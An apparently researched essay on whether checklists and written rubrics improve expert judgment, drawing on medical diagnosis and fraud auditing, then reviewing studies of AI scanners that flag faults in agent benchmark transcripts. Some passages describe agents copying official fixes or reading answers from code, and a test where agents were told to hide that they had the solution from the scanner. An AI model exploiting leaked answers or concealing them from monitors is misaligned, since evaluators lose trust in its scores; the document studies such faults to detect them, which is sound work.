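Ely, Graber and Croskerry, in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), proposed three kinds of checklist for doctors. A general checklist applies to any patient and includes steps such as taking the patient's history oneself instead of relying on a colleague's, and pausing to consider the worst case before settling on a diagnosis. A differential-diagnosis checklist gives the possible causes of one complaint, such as chest pain or dizziness, and marks those that doctors often miss or must not miss. A disease-specific checklist covers the pitfalls of a single condition. The one for ankle injuries includes a reminder that a cold foot may mean damage to nerves or blood vessels.

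Ely used the differential-diagnosis lists in his clinic for two years. In one case, a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still short of breath after treatment. The list for breathlessness prompted Ely and a junior doctor to order a blood test, and a scan then found clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn against reading much into this case. On many other occasions the list changed nothing, or led to further tests that came back negative.

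They also doubted that the success of surgical checklists would carry over to diagnosis. People in the operating room can watch a nurse count the sponges, but they have no similar way to check that a doctor has really considered another diagnosis. Doctors also tend to diagnose alone, over hours or months, with no fixed moment for reading a list. An evaluation team, by contrast, can always stop to read one before publishing a score.

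### Rechecking electrocardiograms and heart examinations

In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) tested a checklist for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The steps were to calculate the heart rate, confirm the rhythm, look for enlarged chambers and poor blood supply, and check the intervals between waves. Fifteen cardiology fellows, each with 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs, interpreted 12 difficult recordings in their usual way. They then rechecked six of the recordings without the checklist and the other six with it.

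The fellows corrected 1.8% of their errors when they rechecked from memory and 19.2% when they used the list, which still left about four-fifths uncorrected. Rechecking from memory achieved so little because it made almost as many readings worse (seven) as it improved (eight). With the list, the fellows improved 19 readings and made four worse.

Every fellow rechecked without the list first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The fellows also spent longer on each recording with the list, an average of 63 seconds compared with 35 without it. But extra effort alone probably doesn't explain the result. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) compared the list with an instruction to analyse the ECG again, and tracked readers' eye movements. With the list, readers looked more closely at the listed features and corrected 0.27 errors per ECG, compared with 0.04 with the instruction.

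In another experiment, which used heart examinations on a simulator, Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2013) found that a checklist improved diagnosis only when the doctors could go back and collect more information. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) gives the accuracy as 51% with the checklist and 46% without. An evaluator who has only a summary of a run may be in a similar position to the doctors who could not collect more information. The question "Did the agent have network access?" is of little use to her unless she can open the transcript or start the environment.

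### Supplying content or saying "think again"

The ECG list helps by naming features to look at. A general checklist mostly prompts people to reconsider, on the theory that they make mistakes by jumping to conclusions. In studies that compare the two, lists that name specific features tend to work better.

AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues (2013) that used two of the checklists proposed by Ely and colleagues, a general checklist and a list of possible causes. In the experiment, 188 medical students in Japan diagnosed five written cases from first impressions and then again after reading each checklist. In the group that read the general checklist first, correct diagnoses rose from 60% to 62%, and then to 67% after the students read the list of causes. The other group read the list of causes first and improved from 53% to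 59%, then gained only one more point after reading the general checklist.

The list of causes helped with the three harder cases, but accuracy fell on the two easier ones. Some students had presumably started with the right answer and changed it because of the list. The groups came from different universities and the researchers did not randomly assign students to them, so comparisons between the groups are weak. Seeing the cases again may also explain some of the gains within each group.

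Other trials of "think again" tools have been disappointing. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave medical professionals misleading cases along with SLOW, a tool that prompts users to slow down and counter particular biases. According to AHRQ, the tool made no significant difference. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) also used misleading cases, with ECGs, and found that neither a checklist about biases nor one about ECG features reduced errors overall, though the researchers thought the checklists might help novices.

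An evaluation team could apply the same distinction. "Have you considered other explanations for this score?" is a general prompt. A specific checklist for a low score would name possible explanations, such as a blocked network, an expired web service, a refusal entered through the submission tool, or an answer key that rejects valid answers. The checklist takes more work to write and must be updated as new faults appear, but it gives the reviewer specific faults to check for.

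### Reviews of the trials

Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 25 diagnostic checklists, of which researchers had tested 14 for their effect on diagnosis. Seven improved it, six didn't, and one had mixed results. Better-designed studies reported improvement less often. Four of the five before-and-after studies reported a significant improvement, compared with two of the six randomised trials. One of those two trials, by Kok and colleagues, used X-rays with several abnormalities. Doctors found 50.1% of the abnormalities when they had a list of commonly missed ones and 41.9% when they didn't.

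The review also overstates the results of two of the ECG experiments. It says errors fell from 279 to 70 in the 2013 experiment, but those totals cover different numbers of readings, and each is the number of errors people made on a first look minus the number they corrected on a second. It also says that readers in the eye-tracking experiment corrected 27% of their errors with the list and 4% without, apparently because it mistook errors per ECG for percentages.

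The meta-analysis *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 participants, on checklists and other aids to clinical reasoning. After excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, it estimated an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one, which is a gain far too small to turn a novice into an expert.

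The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so it doesn't confirm that lists with content work better than general prompts. Such differences are hard to detect with 26 studies, and the direct comparisons are probably more informative. It is reasonable to expect lists with content to work better, but this hasn't been established.

The evidence on experience is also mixed. Sibbald and colleagues found that novices benefited disproportionately from an ECG checklist. But Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, found no benefit when they tested one on 31 paediatricians in Spain. Each read ten children's ECGs for signs of a risk of sudden death. Those with the checklist recognised 72.5% of the dangerous recordings and those without it 79.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest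 that a checklist may not be enough for people who lack specialist knowledge. A paediatrician who has trouble measuring an interval on an ECG gains little from an instruction to check whether it exceeds 0.46 seconds.

Years of practice did not make up for this. Paediatricians with at least 20 years of experience did slightly worse than their juniors, although the difference could be due to chance. The senior paediatricians may have read few abnormal ECGs in that time, or seldom learned whether their readings were correct.

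### Red flags in fraud auditing

Auditors of a company's accounts also have to assess the risk that its managers have falsified them. Many use a questionnaire of red flags, such as weak financial controls or management bonuses that depend on reported profits. Researchers compiled these lists largely from past frauds, much as developers of benchmark checklists drew on past faults.

Karen Pincus (1989), in *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud*, had auditors assess two cases, one of which involved fraud. Some used a questionnaire and some did not. Those who used it considered a wider and more uniform set of warning signs, but their assessments of the honest company were not significantly different, and they did worse on the fraud case.

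Asare and Wright (2004) found something similar in an experiment with a company that had committed fraud. Auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than auditors who had none. Because the experiment didn't include an honest company, it doesn't show whether the checklist made auditors less perceptive or only less suspicious. Less suspicious auditors would have appeared more accurate when assessing an honest company. An evaluation team that tests its own checklist should therefore include sound runs among the faulty ones.

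Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) compared auditors working unaided with others who used a checklist, a statistical model or an expert system (a program that led them through the assessment in a dialogue). Auditors with the expert system distinguished best between different levels of risk, and their decisions about what to do next were more consistent. Structure can therefore help auditors, but a plain list of warning signs may be the wrong kind because it leaves them to work out how much each sign matters and how to combine the signs.

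Recognizing the warning signs can also require judgment. When Heiman-Hoffman, Morgan and Patton (1996) asked auditors to rank 30 warning signs, they tended to rank management's attitudes above other signs, with client dishonesty highest among those. To mark that sign as present, an auditor must already have recognized that the client is dishonest, which is much of what the questionnaire was supposed to help with.

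### Whether lists narrow attention

A common explanation for such failures is that people with a list stop looking for anything that isn't on it. If so, checklists would be dangerous in AI evaluation, where new models may fail in ways nobody has listed.

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group only gave a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked the diagnoses they were considering. A third group did the same using a printed list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right answer for half of the patients. The researchers warned these students that the right answer might not be on the list.

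| Help the students had | Correct final diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among those they wrote down | Average confidence (scale of 10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | not recorded | 59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% | 69% | 65 |
| Instruction, and a list with the answer | 75% | 89% | 73 |
| Instruction, and a list without the answer | 43% | 66% | 68 |

Students did much better with a list that included the correct diagnosis. A list that omitted it may have done some harm, but the drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. After adjustment for case difficulty, the estimated effect was a loss of three percentage points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of nine. Students with an incomplete list wrote down about as many diagnoses and ordered about as many tests as students with no list, so there is little sign that the list narrowed their search.

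Taken at face value, these figures also imply how complete a list has to be to improve accuracy. If it contains the answer in a share c of cases, the expected accuracy is 0.43 + 0.32c. This exceeds the 49% of unaided students when c is above 19%, and the 53% of students who had only the instruction when c is above 31%. A list of common evaluation faults could probably pass either threshold, even if each new model introduced some new faults.

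More worryingly, the students' adjusted confidence rose by about ten points with either list, whether or not the list contained the answer. Working through 17 possibilities makes people feel thorough. An evaluation team might likewise defend a spurious score more firmly after completing a checklist that didn't cover the fault.

The other experiments also give little support to narrowing. In Pincus's study, auditors who used the questionnaire considered more warning signs but did worse on the fraud case. One possible reason is dilution, where a few serious signs count for less among dozens of reassuring answers. On Shimizu and colleagues' easy cases, students seem to have done worse because the list gave them too many ideas.

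The data from Costa-Orvay and colleagues do not support their suggestion that a checklist can cause false alarms by restricting attention to its own items. Paediatricians with the checklist recognised 83.3% of the recordings that were not dangerous, compared with 79.7% for those without it, so they raised no more false alarms. One of the five dangerous recordings had frequent extra heartbeats, which no item on the checklist named. Comparing the two groups on that recording would have directly tested whether the checklist narrowed attention, but the study reports only combined results for the dangerous recordings.

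Narrowing may still happen in longer or more tiring work than these experiments involved. Pilots and surgical teams can start answering items without looking, and a one-hour experiment can't show what a list does to people who use it every week. But the experiments give more reason to worry about false confidence and about how people combine the answers. Evaluators can address the problem of combining answers by not treating the number of ticks as the result, since a single failed item, such as a grader that passes an empty answer, can be enough to invalidate a score.

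### Letting a rule combine the cues

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl separated gathering evidence from combining it into a verdict. A clinician may be the best person to notice that a patient is evasive, but a formula can weigh the recorded evidence the same way every time, while she may weigh the same cue differently from one day to the next. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared formulas with human judgment on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well.

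Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 psychological and medical studies that compared clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* summarises mechanical prediction as any statistical or algorithmic method that others can fully reproduce without expert interpretation. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The clinicians' level of experience made no clear difference.

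In fraud auditing, Bell and Carcello (2000) fitted a statistical model to warning signs from 77 audits of fraudulent companies and 305 other audits. The model was more accurate than practising auditors on the fraudulent companies and about as accurate on the others. It used the kind of information a questionnaire collects, but it also weighted the answers.

These results weaken the case for the middle view described earlier, in which people follow a written procedure to gather the evidence and then decide for themselves. Meehl's argument suggests almost the reverse: people would use their judgment to gather the evidence, because they can recognise a half-hearted attempt or an ambiguous instruction, and then apply a fixed rule to reach a verdict.

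These findings may not apply to AI evaluation. Researchers could score the predictions in these studies because they eventually learned what had happened to the student or the prisoner. To build a comparable rule, an evaluation team would have to establish the truth for a good sample of past runs, for example by repairing the environment and rerunning them. The rule might also become outdated when a new model fails differently. And in many of these studies the expert and the formula worked from fixed information, whereas an evaluator who has a doubt can gather more evidence.

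### The broken leg

Meehl knew that formulas could miss a decisive fact. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

A fact justifies overriding a formula only if it is clear and its effect is nearly certain. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and generally do no better than the formula alone. Ely and colleagues describe the same habit in doctors who insist on using their own judgment when a decision rule would usually outperform them.

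An invented example shows when it helps to override a rule. A team has 1,000 failed runs and wants to know which failures were spurious. It gives a run one point for each of three cues: a tool returned an error in the first ten messages, the agent used less than a tenth of its token allowance, and its last message mentioned a missing file or service. A run with two or more points counts as a spurious failure. Checks on earlier runs suggest the rule is right 85% of the time, so the team can expect 850 correct verdicts.

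An experienced reviewer judges the same runs and is right 80% of the time. If her errors are independent of the rule's, she is right where the rule is wrong in 0.80 × 0.15 = 12% of runs, and wrong where the rule is right in 0.20 × 0.85 = 17%. She therefore disagrees with the rule on 290 runs and is right on 120 of them.

She then checks the provider's service log and finds an outage during 20 of the runs that the rule had classed as genuine failures. The agents had kept trying to connect until their allowance ran out, so the runs scored too few points. The outage caused 19 of these failures. In the other run, the agent had submitted a wrong final answer before the outage began.

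| When the reviewer overrides the rule | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct verdicts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Only for the recorded outage | 20 | 19 | 1 | 868 |
| Whenever she disagrees | 290 | 120 | 170 | 800 |

If she makes n overrides and a share q of them are right, the number of correct verdicts changes by n(2q − 1), so overriding helps only if she is right more than half the time when she overrides. This is hard because the rule is wrong about only 15% of runs. She has to pick out cases where it is much more likely than usual to be wrong, and the outage let her do that.

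Overriding the rule whenever she disagrees with it is the same as discarding it, so the last row gives her own accuracy, 80%. If she were right 90% of the time, her verdicts would be correct for 900 runs, and the team should discard the rule. The team therefore needs to measure her accuracy as well as the rule's, rather than rely on her confidence.

The formula weights both kinds of error equally. If wrongly excusing a failure does three times as much harm as wrongly counting one, an override that excuses a failure should be right more than 75% of the time. The outage still meets that threshold, but a vague feeling that the agent could have done better probably doesn't.

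A "broken leg", a rare fact that should override the rule but isn't covered by it, can also become a cue. After the first case, the team could add "service outage during the run" to the rule so that nobody has to rediscover the problem.

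## How well AI models applying written rubrics match expert verdicts

A fixed rule can combine cues such as an early tool error or a service outage, but someone first has to find those cues in the transcript. Researchers have begun using AI models to find them by applying a written rubric to hundreds of transcripts or thousands of tasks. This also tests whether evaluators' skill can be written down. The model gets only the rubric, with no apprenticeship, so if the rubric captures the skill, the model's labels should match the experts'.

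In the refusal study by Dubois and colleagues, a scanner agreed almost perfectly with a researcher. But refusals are often fairly obvious, and Dubois and colleagues note that scanners look more promising on explicit signs of cheating than on subtle ones.

### Four faults and two scanners

In July 2026, Mohl and colleagues published a harder test. They took four kinds of fault from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist:

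- answer access, where the agent can reach the answer or something that gives it away
- guessing, where the agent has a fair chance of passing without doing the task
- ambiguous format, where the instructions leave the form of the answer open, so a correct answer may fail
- tool failure, where a tool or outside service that the task requires doesn't work

Five people labelled 770 transcripts on the 0-to-3 severity scale described earlier, and the team revised its scanner prompts against those labels. It then froze the prompts and ran them with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on new transcripts from five benchmarks. The team had not used three of the benchmarks in development, and the other two, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, supplied new tasks. People reviewed 742 of the test transcripts.

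Three measures summarise the results. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the scanner flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real faults. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

F1 is 1 only if the scanner finds every fault and raises no false alarms, and it is low if the scanner misses most faults or if most of its alarms are false. In the table, a fault counts as real if people scored it 2 or 3.

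| Fault | Real faults in the sample | GPT-5.4: sensitivity, precision, F1 | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity, precision, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 19 | 0.93, 0.62, 0.74 | 0.44, 0.69, 0.54 |
| Answer access | 62 | 0.70, 0.39, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.62, 0.50 |
| Ambiguous format | 20 | 0.25, 0.37, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.31, 0.37 |
| Tool failure | 10 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.27 | 0.17, 0.12, 0.14 |

The estimates are rough because real faults were rare. With only ten tool failures, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00.

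The figures are estimates for all the test transcripts, including those nobody read. In the sample people read, GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 ambiguous formats, or 70%. But people read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts than of the flagged ones, so each of the six missed faults represents many others in the unread transcripts. After correcting for this, Mohl and colleagues estimated the sensitivity at 25%.

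For tool failures, GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 sounds respectable, but its F1 is only 0.27. Rearranging the formula gives the precision:

precision = F1 × sensitivity / (2 × sensitivity − F1) = 0.27 × 0.74 / (1.48 − 0.27) ≈ 0.17.

Only about one in six of the scanner's flags was right. It wrongly flagged just 11% of sound transcripts, but these far outnumbered the faulty ones. GPT-5.4's figures imply that about 3% of the transcripts had a tool failure. In 1,000 transcripts, the scanner would catch 22 of the 30 faulty ones and wrongly flag 107 of the 970 sound ones, so 22 of its 129 flags would be right. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because the scanner would label about 88% of the transcripts correctly, while one that never flagged anything would label 97% correctly.

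Even with low precision, the scanner saves reading. Someone who checks its flags reads about six transcripts for every real tool failure, compared with about 33 when opening transcripts at random. A team can also check whatever either of the two models flags, which raised sensitivity for ambiguous formats to 0.61, with a precision of 0.30.

The scanners also found real faults. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting code without running the scripts. Another task asked for the colour of a line, and the grader accepted "blue" but not "light blue". On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Mohl and colleagues believe they are the first to report the problems with guessing and answer access in CORE-Bench.

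### Where the scanners misread the benchmark

CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because setting up the software is part of reproducing a paper, but GPT-5.4 often reported the agent's trouble with packages as a tool failure. CVE-Bench tasks involve looking for data that a web application is meant to hide, and the scanners flagged almost every run as possibly accessing the answer.

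The third misreading came from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In one conversation, a customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the other party replied with the order number. GPT-5.4 treated the reply as leaking information the AI should have looked up, and scored it 3. Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the AI as playing the customer and scored it 0, as the human reviewers did. None of the development transcripts included conversations with a customer.

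A person who knew these benchmarks would probably not make such mistakes, and a sentence or two would be enough to correct each one. The mistakes seem to come more from missing context than from lacking a skill that nobody can put into words.

But missing context doesn't fully explain the CORE-Bench errors. Sonnet 4.6 had the same prompt as GPT-5.4, and it correctly treated the package trouble as part of the task. The prompt also contained a general rule that should have covered many of these cases. Under that rule, installable packages don't count as tools, and a "command not found" message means the command line is working properly. Unless most of the trouble was something else, such as downloads that timed out, GPT-5.4 was given the relevant rule and failed to apply it, just as Ryle's chess pupil had trouble applying his maxims.

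Some disagreement arose because the human reviewers and the scanner had different instructions. A rare tool failure with an unclear effect scored 1 under the reviewers' rubric, but the scanner's prompt set a score of 2, which counts as a flag, for even a single timeout. The scanner was also told to flag doubtful cases of answer access, because a person could check them later. Mohl and colleagues report that people usually scored ambiguous cases 1 and that scanners often scored them higher.

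The guessing prompt was the only one of the four with a numerical threshold, a score of 2 for tasks where uninformed guessing would succeed at least 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best on guessing, which fits the advice to replace adjectives in a checklist with numbers. But guessing may just be easier to judge, since the number of plausible answers is often clear from the instructions.

### How many clean transcripts are enough

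A team may also want to use a scanner to show that a benchmark is sound. It then needs to know how many transcripts to scan without finding a fault before it can rule out a high fault rate. The earlier calculation for a human reader can be extended to any reader. If a share f of transcripts contains the fault and the reader's sensitivity is s, the chance of reading n transcripts and finding nothing is

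(1 − fs)^n.

When f is 5%, a person with 80% sensitivity needs about 75 clean transcripts to bring this chance below 5%. Mohl and colleagues assumed 50% sensitivity for scanners, which makes the chance 0.975^n and raises the number of transcripts needed to about 120.

The assumed sensitivity of 50% was meant to be cautious, but the measured sensitivity was lower in five of the eight combinations of fault and scanner. The table applies the formula to some of the measured values, again for a fault that occurs in 5% of transcripts.

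| Reader | Sensitivity | Clean transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 on guessing | 93% | 63 |
| Person, as assumed | 80% | 74 |
| Scanner, as assumed | 50% | 119 |
| GPT-5.4 on ambiguous format | 25% | 239 |
| Sonnet 4.6 on tool failure | 17% | 351 |

A team that relied on Sonnet 4.6 and stopped after 120 transcripts would have a 36% chance of finding no tool failures, even though 5% of transcripts contained one.

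A transcript counts as clean in this calculation only if it has no flags or a person has checked and rejected them all. At GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate for tool failures, 120 sound transcripts would produce about 13 flags to check. The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but ten runs of the same task usually share its faults, so 120 runs of 12 tasks provide less information about a benchmark than single runs of 120 tasks.

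Some faults leave no trace in the transcript. During development, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct solution, told them not to reveal that they had it, and hid those instructions from the scanner. The agents often still worked through the task honestly, and some submitted their own solutions and failed. These transcripts rarely contained clear evidence for scanners to flag. Scanners flagged almost every run in which the agent was told to reveal that it had the answer, but real agents seldom reveal this.

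### Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchGuard

Wang and colleagues applied a rubric mainly to the files that define each task. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, produced the earlier estimate that about a quarter of benchmark tasks have a major fault. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading is often more complicated.

The tool uses two AI agents. The first collects the files for each task. The second reads the instruction, the tests and any files that describe the environment, then classifies each problem it finds as major or minor and cites the supporting files. An audit costs about $0.60 per task, or about $300 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

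The auditor rates a fault's severity by judging whether most of five hypothetical competent developers would write a passing solution if given the instruction without the tests. A fault is minor if a developer could overcome it with deliberate work, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

The strongest check of the tool used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had independently proposed fixes to 22 tasks, in which Wang and colleagues counted 21 faults that could mislead an agent. The audit, which in this case also read transcripts, found 14 of the 21 faults and came close on another three. It produced 24 findings on these tasks, so its strict precision was 58.3%. That is a lower bound, because the maintainers may not have fixed every real fault. Human reviewers also checked 11 findings on seven tasks that the maintainers had left alone, and fully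 upheld eight of the findings.

The audit found nine of the 10 faults in instructions but only five of the 11 in environments and graders, though these numbers are small. An auditor can often spot a faulty instruction by comparing it with the tests. Two of the missed grader faults would have been harder to find that way. In one, the tests rejected software that an agent had correctly built with a different tool. In the other, the grader used a version of a library that couldn't load models the same library had produced. Someone who had run the programs might well have noticed both faults.

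The results also depend on how the auditor separates minor faults from major ones. On SWE-bench Pro, it found major faults in 85 of the 731 tasks (12%) and minor faults in another 142, for a total of 31%. OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The totals match only if minor faults count, and even then the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

Another comparison is between BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues used to audit ScienceAgentBench, and a tool built by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on ScienceAgentBench and on BixBench, a computational biology benchmark. Both tools used Claude Opus 4.6, and a third AI model judged whether each finding matched a known fault.

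| Benchmark | Known faults | Found by Auto Benchmark Audit | Found by BenchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| BixBench | 24 | 15 | 13 |

Two extra faults out of 24 are too few to show that one tool is better. If near matches count, both tools found 11 of the 12 faults and 19 of the 24. Auto Benchmark Audit was more precise on BixBench (50.0% against 38.7%). On ScienceAgentBench, the only precision figures available for both tools count near matches, and BenchGuard's was higher (58.1% against 51.9%).

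Both tools may look better on ScienceAgentBench than they are, because AI models originally found the 12 known faults. A fault that AI models tend to overlook would not be on the list, so no tool could lose marks for missing it.

### What transcripts added

Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks with and without transcripts. Adding transcripts raised the share of tasks found to have a major fault by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The auditor had rated only about 53% of the major faults found with transcripts as major when reading the files alone. The files were better for finding leaked tests and vague descriptions, while the transcripts revealed problems that occurred only during a run.

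People checked 25 of the major findings made with transcripts and confirmed 92% of them, compared with 73% of the major findings made from files alone. All 25 came from SWE-bench Verified, while the findings from files alone came from 12 benchmarks, so the comparison overstates the benefit of transcripts if SWE-bench Verified is easy to audit.

An auditor that sees an agent fail a task might assume the task is flawed. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the audit with transcripts also gave major flags to a fair number of tasks that agents had passed. On most of the benchmarks, it flagged at least as many passed tasks as the audit without transcripts did.

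The benefit for BenchGuard was less consistent. According to Mohl and colleagues, full transcripts helped one model find 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench faults instead of 10. For BixBench, only summaries of the transcripts were available, and these did not reliably help. A summary can omit the error message an auditor needs to see why a command failed.

### Why scanners and people disagree

Low agreement between scanners and experts might mean the experts have a skill nobody has written down. It could also come from missing context, badly designed scanners or unreliable human labels, and the study by Mohl and colleagues has signs of all three.

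The largest problem is probably that the scanners had less context than the human reviewers. Both had a rubric, but the reviewers could also consult the benchmark's code, search the web and ask an AI model for help. The scanners had only the transcript and, for some benchmarks, the expected answer. If they had been given the same material and still done much worse, that would be better evidence of tacit skill.

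The scanners could also have been better designed. Mohl and colleagues revised the scanners' prompts by hand and didn't try to maximize their performance. They found that the guessing scanner confused the number of possible answers with whether the agent had tried to guess. They regard their results as a reasonable lower limit on what scanners can do.

The human labels are harder to assess. Mohl and colleagues say that reviewers often had reasonable disagreements and may have missed faults. Reviewers labelled the development transcripts without seeing the scanner's output, but they could see it when labelling the test transcripts, which may have drawn their labels towards it. F1 was higher on the test set in six of the eight combinations, even though one would expect a scanner to do better on the transcripts its makers had used to revise it. The scanner's influence on the labels may explain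 this, but the benchmarks also differed and most of the gaps were small enough to be chance.

Human oversights are a less likely explanation for the scanners' many false alarms, because the reviewer could read a scanner's reasons for flagging a transcript and still disagreed. But the reviewer isn't always right. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the task required official sources for a list of AI models, and the auditor flagged the grader for accepting only a private user's copy of the code for one model. The human reviewer rejected the flag. Wang and colleagues don't give the reviewer's reasons, and the flag seems well supported by the facts they describe.

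The disagreement between the two scanners is the best evidence that the rubric's wording was insufficient. Mohl and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences on the 0-to-3 scale more than small ones. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same prompt and transcripts, but their agreement on tool failures was only 0.18. On answer access, two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed at 0.74, while the two models agreed with each other only about as well as they agreed with people. So the differences weren't just random variation between runs, and each model seems to have consistently applied its own interpretation of the rubric.

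This still isn't evidence of a skill that no one could write down. A clearer rubric might have made the models' results more similar, or one model may have been worse at following instructions.

### What success would prove

Even perfect agreement between a scanner and the experts would not prove that the rubric was enough, because the model might be adding its own judgment. Wang and colleagues give an example from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. One question asked what kind of place a painting was made for, and the answer key gave "royal palace". The auditor recognised the painting as an *Annunciation* by Fra Angelico, made for a convent in Florence, and a human reviewer agreed that the key was wrong. The rubric lists incorrect answers as a kind of fault, but it contains nothing about Renaissance painting. A newcomer with the same rubric and no knowledge of art could have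 passed the question as sound.

The same problem arises with the five imaginary developers. That part of the rubric identifies the judgment to make but leaves it to the auditor, who needs a good idea of what competent developers would understand from an instruction. A model may have picked this up from the code and discussions in its training data, while a person usually learns it by working with developers.

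If a model were trained to find faults, its success would be even weaker evidence for checklists. METR's 2024 criterion for some spurious failures was that GPT-4 could be trained to spot them accurately. But a model can learn a pattern from labelled examples without anyone stating a rule, much as Polanyi's medical student learned to read X-rays. Its success would show that the faults can be recognised, but not that anyone had described how to recognise them.

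Whether the judgment comes from the rubric or the model can matter even to an organisation that only wants reliable labels. If it comes from the model, the labels could change when the organisation switches models, even if the rubric stays the same. The organisation would need to check each new model against people, and it couldn't assume that the rubric would work for new staff.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would plant faults in half of a set of tasks and leave the other half sound, so they would know which tasks were faulty without relying on anyone's label. The readers would be experienced evaluators, newcomers who can program, and several AI models. Within each group, some readers would get a one-sentence question about whether anything other than ability had decided the result. Others would get the full rubric, and the rest would get the rubric with a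 page of notes on the benchmark. All readers would have the same files, and none would see anyone else's labels.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Experienced evaluators miss many planted faults or often disagree | Human labels are an unreliable standard |
| Models do as well with one sentence as with the rubric | The models supply the judgment |
| Newcomers do much better with the rubric and match the experienced evaluators | The rubric carries the skill |
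| The notes remove most of the remaining gap | Readers lacked context |
| A reworded rubric removes most of the gap | The first rubric was badly designed |
| Experienced evaluators stay well ahead after all these changes | They have a skill that nobody has yet written down |

The newcomers are essential because they know less about software and evaluation than a model does, so they depend more on the written words. Planting the faults would also save a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 real faults are needed to measure sensitivity to within ten percentage points. If a fault occurred naturally in 10% of transcripts, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100.
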